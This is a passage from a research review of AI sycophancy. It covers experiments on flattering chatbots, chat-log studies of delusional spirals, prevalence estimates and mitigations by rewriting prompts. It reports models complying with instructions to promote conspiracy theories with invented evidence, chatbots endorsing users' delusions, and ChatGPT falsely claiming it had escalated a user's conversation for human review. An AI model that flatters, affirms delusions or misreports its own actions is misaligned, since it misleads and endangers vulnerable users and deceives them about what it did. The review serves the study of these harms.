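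Any such rule also has to define a fair selection. The simplest definition is equal space for both sides, but that wouldn't help the flu-shot user. If the bot always reported one fact for safety and one for danger, the two would cancel out, and she would stay at 50% however long she talked to it. She needs a selection that reflects the actual 60–40 split. Leung and Urminsky make the related point that broader results about where Barack Obama was born could expose some people to more misinformation.

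One could instead require the overall impression an answer gives to be accurate, as well as each statement. A chatbot that met this standard would not mislead by leaving things out, so the standard would be enough for questions of fact. Costello and colleagues found that some models come closer to it than others. They told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied, but GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and left people believing it less. The experiment does not show whether OpenAI achieved this through training or by other means. There is also no routine way yet to check overall impressions as one would check facts, because the check would have to compare what the chatbot said with everything relevant that it left out.

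## What does sycophantic advice do to people in experiments?

When researchers tell a chatbot to take the user's side, people become surer that they were right in a quarrel and slightly more extreme in their politics. The evidence that ordinary chatbots have such effects is weaker. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the broadest so far, an ordinary chatbot brought people's decisions closer together despite its slant toward the user. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what they compared the sycophantic chatbot with.

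### Quarrels with other people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence of harm in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong every time, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

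Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer of one of four posts that the forum had condemned and GPT-4o had excused. They read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum, without being told the forum's verdict.

In the third experiment of Cheng, Lee and colleagues' preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o in a live chat of eight turns. To qualify, each had to recall a conflict very similar to one of four examples: a dispute over boundaries in a relationship, meddling in someone else's business, excluding someone, or making someone uncomfortable. This requirement ruled out 881 of the 1,713 people recruited. The team instructed GPT-4o to treat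 the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, improving the situation or changing their own behaviour. The table gives the difference in ratings between people who got the sycophantic reply and people who got the disapproving one.

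| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply credited to an AI or a person | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. The tone of the reply made no significant difference to their judgements. Participants trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it did not sway them significantly less. Replies had more influence on participants who considered the adviser objective.

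Improving factual accuracy would change little in a reply such as "Your behaviour was reasonable". The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view.

The experiments do not show how much harm the flattery did by itself, because they compared the sycophantic chatbot with a disapproving one. In the live chats, participants' belief that they were right averaged about 5.2 with the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 with the disapproving one. Praise may have raised the first figure, or criticism may have lowered the second. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Their sycophantic chatbot was realistic, since it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, but few people use a chatbot instructed to condemn them. In the live chats,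 nobody knew who had really been in the wrong, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

A later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did include a neutral chatbot, made by generating ordinary replies and using a second model call to remove any validating language. The team includes the researchers who trained models to be warm. In one experiment, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict. Those with the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those with the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This doesn't refute the earlier result, since blaming someone else is different from feeling right or refusing to apologise, but it suggests that some of the large differences in the table come from the disapproving chatbot.

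### Political opinions

The experiments on political attitudes in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* had a better comparison group. According to Hedrih, the first experiment divided 1,083 Americans into four groups. Three discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was told to validate people's views in one group, told to question them in another, and given no special instructions in the third. The fourth group talked to GPT-4o about owning cats and dogs. A second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

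*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The control group's chat about pets neither flattered nor challenged anyone's politics, so these figures separate the effect of validation from the effect of criticism. The experiments on quarrels could not do this. Both effects are small, but each came from one short conversation.

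The harmful result came from a chatbot instructed to flatter people. The chatbot without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted that it would. Iyer takes this to mean that the default model was not sycophantic in this setting, but it may have flattered people who then discounted the flattery.

A third experiment traced most of the effect on attitudes to one-sided facts. When its chatbots offered no facts, people who talked to a validating one ended up no more extreme than people who talked to a disagreeable one. Praise and agreement alone seem to have little effect on political opinions, at least in a short chat.

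### Thirty decisions and a group with no chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann tested the effect of an ordinary chatbot on a much wider range of decisions. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults, who each made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. Some had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on the participant's preferences, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to invest, or whether to support a policy that would raise incomes but also cause inflation. The economists took the tasks from an earlier study, so they could not pick tasks that suited a conclusion.

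Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or talked to one of two chatbots for between two and a half and four minutes. One chatbot had instructions that imitated the style of consumer products such as ChatGPT. The other had the same instructions, plus one to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Each participant made several decisions under each of the three conditions. Half of the chats used GPT-4o and half used GPT-5.2.

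The ordinary chatbot had a 29-point bias towards arguments for the user's leaning, and 62% of its arguments supported her side. The more sycophantic version had a 59-point bias, and 77% of its arguments supported her side.

If people took this advice at face value, those who leaned towards sending the stranger a lot would send more, those who leaned towards sending little would send less, and the gap between them would grow. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this gap across all the tasks, in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chatbot:

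| Condition | Change among people leaning towards a higher choice | Change among people leaning towards a lower choice | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | −0.11 | +0.10 | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | −0.01 | +0.02 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot moved both groups towards each other and narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The extra sycophancy undid nearly all of this benefit, but it did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. The remaining difference of 0.03 between those two conditions could easily be chance.

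The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the change was statistically significant in only ten, even by a lenient standard. By the same standard, the gap widened significantly in one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. The change did not differ significantly between moral and other decisions, or between subjective decisions and those with a correct answer.

People can converge and still all be wrong, so convergence alone doesn't prove that the advice was good. But where there was a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. People also converged more when the chatbot stated more objective facts and mentioned a number close to the correct answer. These patterns suggest that people learned something from it. Neither the length of the chat nor the number of questions the chatbot asked predicted convergence, so extra time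 to think is a less likely explanation.

Of 249 researchers surveyed in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would make people's choices diverge, and only 10% expected convergence as large as the experiment found. The survey had asked about sycophancy first, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that this may have made the researchers more pessimistic.

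### Discounting the flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users correct for the flattery they expect from a chatbot. If so, users err only when a chatbot flatters them more than they are used to.

A simplified version of the idea, with made-up numbers, shows how this works. Two people are deciding how much of their $3 to send. One leans towards $2 and the other towards $1, so the gap between them, $G$, is $1. The chatbot has information that points to $1.50, but it shifts its advice by an amount $b$ towards whatever the user favours. Each user expects a shift of $e$ and subtracts it. If each gives weight $w$ to the corrected advice and $1-w$ to her own first thought, the gap afterwards is

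$$(1-w)\,G + 2w\,(b-e)$$

When users expect exactly the slant they get, $b$ equals $e$ and the second term is zero, however large the slant is. With a weight of 0.2, the gap then falls from $1 to 80 cents. If the chatbot shifts its advice by 30 cents more than they expect, the gap falls only to 92 cents. The gap grows only if the unexpected part of the slant is more than half the original gap, here 50 cents.

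The account fits the main results. People converged less with the more sycophantic chatbot, which flattered them more than they were used to. People who used AI less than once a week also converged less, and they presumably had less idea what to expect. The account also implies that a sudden jump in flattery, such as the GPT-4o update of April 2025, would mislead people more than the same amount of flattery once they knew about it.

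Other findings make it less likely that users consciously correct for flattery. In the political experiments, participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", and according to the preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often as users of the disapproving one did. People who don't notice a bias can hardly correct for it deliberately, though they may have learned to give a chatbot's agreement little weight without thinking about why.

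The formula also makes the correction look easier than it is. A user who knows that advice is 30 cents too high can subtract 30 cents, but she cannot work out which argument a chatbot left out. The ordinary chatbot devoted 38% of its arguments to the other side, which may explain the convergence just as well as any discounting. Conlon and Schwardmann did not find that users gave extra weight to arguments against their leaning, but they describe all these tests of mechanism as exploratory.

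### Three weeks of conversations

The experiments so far all measured people after brief chats, but people who confide in a chatbot may do so for months. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks in early 2026. Participants in three of the groups had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns each with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a fourth group had none. They discussed possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical approval could do harm. The chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations.

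People who used the sycophantic chatbot still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but their preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than that of people who used the neutral one. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by other people, with a difference of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with others, so the difference was in how they felt about other people's company. The researchers planned this measure in advance but classed it as exploratory. The comparison was also with a neutral chatbot, so it doesn't show that people were worse off than they would have been without any chatbot.

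Several expected harms did not appear. People with the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views, no less intellectually humble, and no more likely to rate themselves above the average person than the neutral group. In the experiments on politics, however, sycophantic chatbots did inflate such self-ratings. Emotional well-being did not differ between users of the three chatbots.

The trial therefore suggests a different harm from the one in the simulations, where a user grows steadily more confident in a false belief. Validation made human company seem slightly less satisfying, and removing false statements would not obviously change that.

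In another trial, Fang and colleagues assigned people to different conditions for four weeks. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports that the conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more prone to problematic use. This association is weak evidence that the chatbot caused their loneliness, because lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

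### Why the experiments disagree

The four main experiments differ in almost every part of their design:

| Subject | Sycophantic chatbot compared with | Exposure | What researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real quarrels | Disapproving chatbot | One chat of eight turns | Belief in being right, willingness to repair | More conviction, less willingness |
| Politics | Chat about pets | One short chat | Strength and certainty of opinions | Small increase, but no significant increase in extremity from an ordinary chatbot |
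| Thirty decisions | No chat | About three minutes per decision | Choices, most with money at stake | Convergence, which extra sycophancy almost removed |
| Personal advice | Neutral chatbot | 12 chats over three weeks | Advice-seeking, feelings about other people | Small shift towards the chatbot |

The findings conflict less when we compare only experiments with similar controls. Two of the experiments compared an ordinary chatbot with either no chat or a chat about pets, and neither found that the chatbot made people more extreme. The large effects in the quarrel experiments are differences between approval and condemnation, so they don't show how an ordinary chatbot compares with a neutral control.

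The results still conflict for chatbots that researchers deliberately made more sycophantic. These chatbots strengthened people's political opinions but did not make choices diverge in the 30 decisions. The instructions and the outcomes measured were different, and it is easier to express a stronger opinion than to act on one when money is at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann also accept that flattery may have more effect on matters close to a person's identity, such as politics and conflicts between groups. Their own moral tasks showed no such effect, but these mostly involved small sums and strangers.

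The effect may also depend on how much relevant information the chatbot has. It can explain a tax schedule or the odds of a lottery to someone confused by them, and that information can outweigh a slant in how it presents them. In a quarrel, all its information about the dispute comes from one of the two people involved. It can add little except an outside view, which a sycophantic chatbot doesn't give. None of the experiments tested this explanation directly, but it fits the finding that convergence was stronger when the chatbot supplied more facts.

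Averages are also a poor measure of rare outcomes. An experiment with 1,510 people and three-minute chats cannot measure a danger that may take weeks to develop and affect only a small minority.

### Do people want to be flattered?

Several experiments suggest that users reward flattery, so competition could make chatbots more sycophantic even if today's do little harm. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, and in the live chats they said they were 13% more likely to use the sycophantic chatbot again for similar questions. Participants in the political experiments also preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones.

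Ibrahim and colleagues gave 500 people short, unlabelled conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and asked which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

People can prefer a validating chatbot even if they learn less from it. The Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Participants enjoyed a validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to a challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. A popular chatbot with its default settings had much the same effects as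 the validating one.

Conlon and Schwardmann found the opposite when they increased sycophancy above the usual level. On five-point scales, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this was only marginally significant. Their answer about wanting it again had a small chance of determining which chatbot they got, so they had some reason to answer honestly. The differences are tiny, but they give developers no reason to add flattery.

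Both sets of findings make sense if people like a moderate amount of validation and default chatbots already provide it. The experiments that found people prefer flattery mostly compared it with challenge, condemnation or carefully neutral replies. Conlon and Schwardmann compared flattery with a chatbot that already took the user's side. Naveed and Fain tested versions that were more and less validating than the default, and the default scored highest for satisfaction (4.41 out of 5) and trust (4.26). The version that put accuracy first scored 3.76 and 3.73, but people exchanged about as many messages with it as with the others despite its lower ratings.

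*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates impressions of uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and finds that some are associated with more trust in a chatbot and others with less. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which examined users' discussions of ChatGPT, reports that many found the flattery irritating, especially in opening lines. Others said they had come to depend on ChatGPT's validation, and some compared this to an addiction.

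Companies show little sign of competing to make their models more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the standard opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but 73.5% were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the exaggerated version. Average sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. The comparison covers only first replies about the 30 decisions, so it could miss a rise in flattery about people's relationships or in long conversations.

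A stable level of sycophancy is still a problem if it is too high. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will reduce it, and Conlon and Schwardmann's evidence doesn't suggest otherwise. Users mildly dislike more flattery than they get now, but in several experiments they also gave lower ratings to chatbots that flattered them less.

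## What do the records of real delusional spirals show?

In the records of delusional spirals that researchers have been able to read, the chatbots agreed with their users most of the time, and much of what the chatbots wrote was false. The records are good evidence that sycophancy accompanies spirals, but they don't show whether a chatbot could contribute to one using only true statements. They also come almost entirely from people who say a chatbot harmed them, so they can't show how many others had similar conversations without being harmed.

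### Nineteen people's chat logs

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) assembled the largest collection of these records for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They found participants through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, through the Human Line Project (a support organisation for people who say that AI has harmed them), and through journalists. After leaving out logs with no sign of delusion, eight that were not in English, and some that they could not parse, they had logs from 19 people, who had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. About half had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half had discussed whether the AI was sentient. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

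The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, each with a definition and examples. Gemini 3 Flash then scored how well each code fitted every message, using the three messages before it as context. To check the scores, people rated 560 of the messages. The table gives the average rate across participants, so that the heaviest user (121,415 messages) doesn't dominate. It also gives the number of flagged messages in the check that most raters agreed with.

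| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Flags that human raters upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Brought up themes such as awakening or emergence | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Summarised what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
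| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

The 37.5% figure for grand significance is one of the least reliable. If raters had upheld flags at the same rate throughout, the true share would be nearer 12%, but 13 messages are too few to be sure, and the raters often disagreed with each other on this code. The rates for affirmation and sentience are much more reliable.

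Moore and colleagues also report that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic. That figure includes messages that only summarised what the user had said, which a good listener also does. The study has no comparison group of ordinary users, so it can't show whether affirming someone in 65% of messages is unusual for GPT-4o.

### Who influenced whom?

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same 19 people to ask whether the chatbots led or followed. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs, but those totals don't show who was influencing whom. The team therefore fitted a model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades:

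$$\text{log-odds that a message endorses a delusion} = \alpha + \sum_m \beta_m z_m$$

α is the speaker's baseline, and each $m$ is one pathway of influence, such as user to chatbot. The quantity $z_m$ rises with each delusional message from the source and decays each time the target speaks. $\beta_m$ sets the strength of its effect.

| Influence | Strength (β) | Target's turns until half has faded | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
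|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect overall because they kept accumulating. A version of the model in which chatbots had no influence on users fitted the logs significantly worse.

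This evidence shows which messages predict which others, but it doesn't prove that one causes another. If a user pastes in a long mystical text, the user and the chatbot may both write about it for the next ten turns, and the statistical model could count the shared topic as influence. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured factors could bias the model's results.

If they are right, though, agreement with the user is only part of the problem. They treat a chatbot's consistency with itself as separate from sycophancy, so a chatbot that stopped deferring to the user could still repeat its earlier claims. Luthra's experiments with simulated users also suggest this, since the models drifted back to affirming delusions soon after a correction.

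### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

On 6 May 2025 Allan Brooks, of Cobourg, Canada, asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms after his eight-year-old son wanted him to watch a video about its digits. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), ChatGPT convinced Brooks over the next three weeks that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. Adler (2025) recounts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that the delusion spread well beyond mathematics. Brooks came to believe that the fate of the world depended on him, that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self proved he could not die. ChatGPT encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to report the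 weaknesses to the US National Security Agency.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". He doubted this and asked whether it was telling the truth. ChatGPT said it was, and that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag and it had triggered another manually. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it told him that the conversation was marked for human review as a serious incident.

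ChatGPT had made all of this up. It cannot trigger a human review or see whether an automatic flag exists, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which explained how to change what ChatGPT remembered and the name it used for him. When he objected, he got a general message about hallucinations.

OpenAI already had tools that could have detected the pattern. Earlier in 2025, it had worked with the MIT Media Lab on classifiers, programs that label features of a conversation, and released them publicly. Adler later ran some of them on Brooks's conversations. In a sample of 200 messages, they labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique, according to TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (2025). Futurism notes that OpenAI had not said whether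 it was using the classifiers. The percentages come from one extreme case, without a comparison to ordinary conversations.

Brooks's story may not be independent evidence, because he may also be one of the 19 people in the chat-log study. Moore and colleagues thank him for connecting them with participants, and one of their anonymous summaries describes a user who became convinced he had discovered a new branch of mathematics.

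### How common are spirals?

The broadest estimate comes from OpenAI. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people a week. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI has since reported more than 900 million users, and the same share would be more than 630,000 people.

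OpenAI warns that some of the people it counts will be false positives. Suppose that 0.02% of users show such signs, and that the detection system finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would report 0.07%, and most of the people it flagged would be false positives. The estimate also doesn't show what made people ill, since some people with psychosis would use ChatGPT regardless of how it behaved. And it may miss someone with a single delusion and no other signs of an emergency.

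Medical records give a narrower but better-checked count. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes written between December 2022 and April 2026 for 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 73 patients who had a psychotic disorder and whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. For 28 of them, the notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse. That is about one in 7,700 of all the patients whose notes were searched.

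The figure that 61% of cases (17 of 28) were first episodes of psychosis comes from this paper. Among patients whose chatbot use was harmless, such as looking up recipes, 18% were having a first episode. But a first episode of psychosis may not be a patient's first mental illness. Of the 28 patients, 25 had previously taken psychiatric medication and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

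The paper describes the 0.013% in one place as a share of everyone receiving mental health care and in another as a share of patients diagnosed with psychosis. The arithmetic fits the first description, so the rate among patients with psychosis must be higher. The true share of all patients is probably also above 0.013%, because a case counted only if a clinician learned about the chatbot and wrote it down. Bergson and colleagues say their estimate "converges" with OpenAI's, but theirs is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users and messages in a single week.

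They also note that 24 of the 28 cases were documented after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Only about 57% of the time they covered falls after that release, so the cases cluster there. A more sycophantic model could explain this, but so could the growth in chatbot use.

A similar search in Denmark covered more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. It found 38 patients, or about 0.07%, whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. The match with OpenAI's figure is a coincidence, since the Danish count includes harms other than delusions.

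The Human Line Project's count of cases gives a minimum for the number of people who believe AI has harmed them. It doesn't show how common such harm is, because nobody knows how many affected people never contact the project. Publicity may also raise the count even if the number of spirals stays the same, and a report to a support group does not establish a diagnosis or a cause. The project has given researchers logs they could not otherwise have obtained.

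### Illness, isolation, long sessions and role-play

Some patients were clearly ill before a chatbot played a major role. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He started spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only after treatment had begun. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) attributes a man's psychosis to drugs, but the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice.

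In other cases, the causes are harder to separate. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports that a 13-year-old girl had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months before her parents took her to hospital. She had a fever and had not slept for a week, so doctors also looked for physical causes. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient with no history of psychosis or mania. She was 36 hours short of sleep when she began using GPT-4o, and she wanted, among other things, a way to talk to her dead brother.

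The chat logs also contain signs of mental illness and loneliness. By my count from the published rates, 15 of the 19 participants each sent at least five messages that Gemini flagged as being about having a mental disorder, including self-diagnoses, and 16 each sent at least five flagged as being about feeling alone or disconnected. The logs don't show whether loneliness led participants to use the chatbot or using the chatbot made them lonely.

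Psychiatrists often explain psychosis as an underlying vulnerability combined with a trigger, such as a strong drug or the end of a relationship. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* considers whether a chatbot could be such a trigger. If so, evidence of earlier illness does not rule out the chatbot as a cause, because the same person might have stayed well with a less sycophantic one. Stevie Chancellor, one of the researchers behind the chat-log study, similarly says in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that AI can start a spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions.

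Long sessions may matter too. In Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025), Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, says that chatbots can struggle to recognise when a long conversation has become absurd. In the chat logs, conversations that followed messages expressing romantic interest went on more than twice as long as others. Romance may have kept people talking, or the most committed users may have been more likely to turn romantic. But length is not harmful in itself, since Nicholls and colleagues found that a long history made some models less safe and others safer. The logs also don't separate out the effect of ChatGPT's memory.

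Role-play can also lead to a spiral. One participant was writing a screenplay with the chatbot, had it play a recurring character, and fell in love with it. Another asked the chatbot to disregard reality. A chatbot that goes along with such requests may, at least at first, be following instructions more than flattering the user.

In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) propose that several of these factors combine in an "amplification spiral", in which a chatbot copies the user's way of speaking, produces material tailored to the user's life and ideas, and validates the result without testing it against reality. In one case from news reports, a man asked ChatGPT to check a receipt from a Chinese restaurant for hidden messages. ChatGPT praised his eye and claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. Some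 evidence supports each of the three behaviours, but Augustin and colleagues present the combined effect as a hypothesis. Adler also sees several causes, including product design and the support that companies offer (quoted in Fortune China, 2025).

Better evidence would match chat logs with medical histories. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to do this, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

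### Were these users like the rational user?

Brooks resembled the naive user in Chandra and colleagues' simulation in one respect. She gets all her evidence from a chatbot that is responding to her views, and Brooks checked ChatGPT's claims by asking ChatGPT. But the simulated user starts out undecided, and few people would start out thinking it as likely as not that they can see the future. If the naive user began by thinking a claim had a one-in-a-million chance of being true, she would need 46 more supporting reports than opposing ones to become 99% sure, compared with 12 more if she started undecided. She would almost never get there, because she would nearly always express disbelief and a sycophantic chatbot would confirm it.

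The model can therefore explain how a person becomes certain of something that already seems plausible, but not how anyone arrives at a wild belief in a single step. Real spirals may reach such beliefs gradually, as a question about pi becomes an interesting idea, then an important one, then a discovery that could save the world. Real users may also regard the chatbot as an expert and give its statements far more weight than one weak piece of evidence.

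In these records, chatbots also respond to doubt differently from the simulated flatterer, which supports the truth whenever the user voices it. When Brooks asked ChatGPT whether it was being honest, it stood by its story. Michael Lines, who is suing OpenAI, told ChatGPT he was worried that he was delusional, and his logs show that it persisted, according to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026). When one participant in the chat-log study showed the chatbot articles that contradicted its claims, it dismissed them. A chatbot that echoed the latest message would have been safer at those moments. This behaviour looks more like the self-consistency that Mehta and colleagues describe, or like flattering the person while rejecting what they are saying.

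Knowing how chatbots work did not reliably protect people either. The patient described by Pierre and colleagues had worked with language models and understood them well. Unlike the informed user in the simulations, though, she may not have allowed for flattery.

### False statements or selective truths?

False statements by chatbots played a large part in the cases described here. ChatGPT invented the reports it claimed to have sent for Brooks. The chatbot in Aquilina's case gave the girl false information about whether someone she liked returned her feelings. Another user came to believe they could see into the future after a chatbot explained some physics incorrectly. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucination alongside sycophancy as a possible cause.

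A chatbot that said only true things could not have made any of these claims, so perfect accuracy would have changed these conversations greatly. Existing accuracy fixes would have helped more with some claims than with others. Adler suggests giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features, which might have stopped the false promises to Brooks. But a chatbot can't retrieve an article about a theory that a user has just invented, so it needs to be willing to judge the theory and say that it is worthless.

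The logs can't rule out harm from selective truths, because none of the 28 codes was designed to detect them. If Gemini's labels are right, at least 35% of chatbot messages affirmed the user without endorsing a delusion. Some of those messages may have contained other falsehoods, and some may have been harmless encouragement. In a January 2026 analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma and others looked for replies that could distort a user's sense of reality. According to Augustin and colleagues' summary, the main way this happened was sycophantic validation, followed by false precision about things nobody could know.

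## How far do instructions, filters and warnings get without retraining?

Developers can make a chatbot noticeably less sycophantic without changing its weights. Two of the most effective methods are rewriting the user's message before the model answers it and handing the conversation to a different model. But the main test of rewriting used single messages, and switching models helps only if the other model's training has made it safer.

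### Turning opinions into questions

A user might write "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds", or ask whether they do. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute measured how much this difference matters. They began with 40 yes-or-no questions with no settled answer, covering hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. They turned each question into ten assertions, ranging from plain statements to "I am convinced that…" and including negative versions and versions about what "the user" believes.

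GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered all 440 prompts ten times. Two models graded the replies for five signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and avoiding disagreement, for a total score out of 15. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to assertions scored higher, especially when the user sounded certain. The paper reports a gap of 24 percentage points, but it's unclear what the percentages measure. If they are shares of the 15-point scale, the gap would be 3.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with a median score of 1.

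Dubois and colleagues then tried to get the same benefit when the user had not asked a question. They report the results in log-odds, which the table converts into odds. The last column shows what each result would mean if half of the untreated replies scored above a chosen level.

| What happened to the user's assertion | Odds of a higher sycophancy score | Replies above the chosen level |
|---|---|---|
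| The model repeated it and replied | – | 50% |
| The model repeated it and replied "without being sycophantic" | 46% lower | 35% |
| The model rewrote it as a question and answered that | 62% lower | 27% |
| A separate model rewrote it, and the first model answered only the question | 81% lower | 16% |

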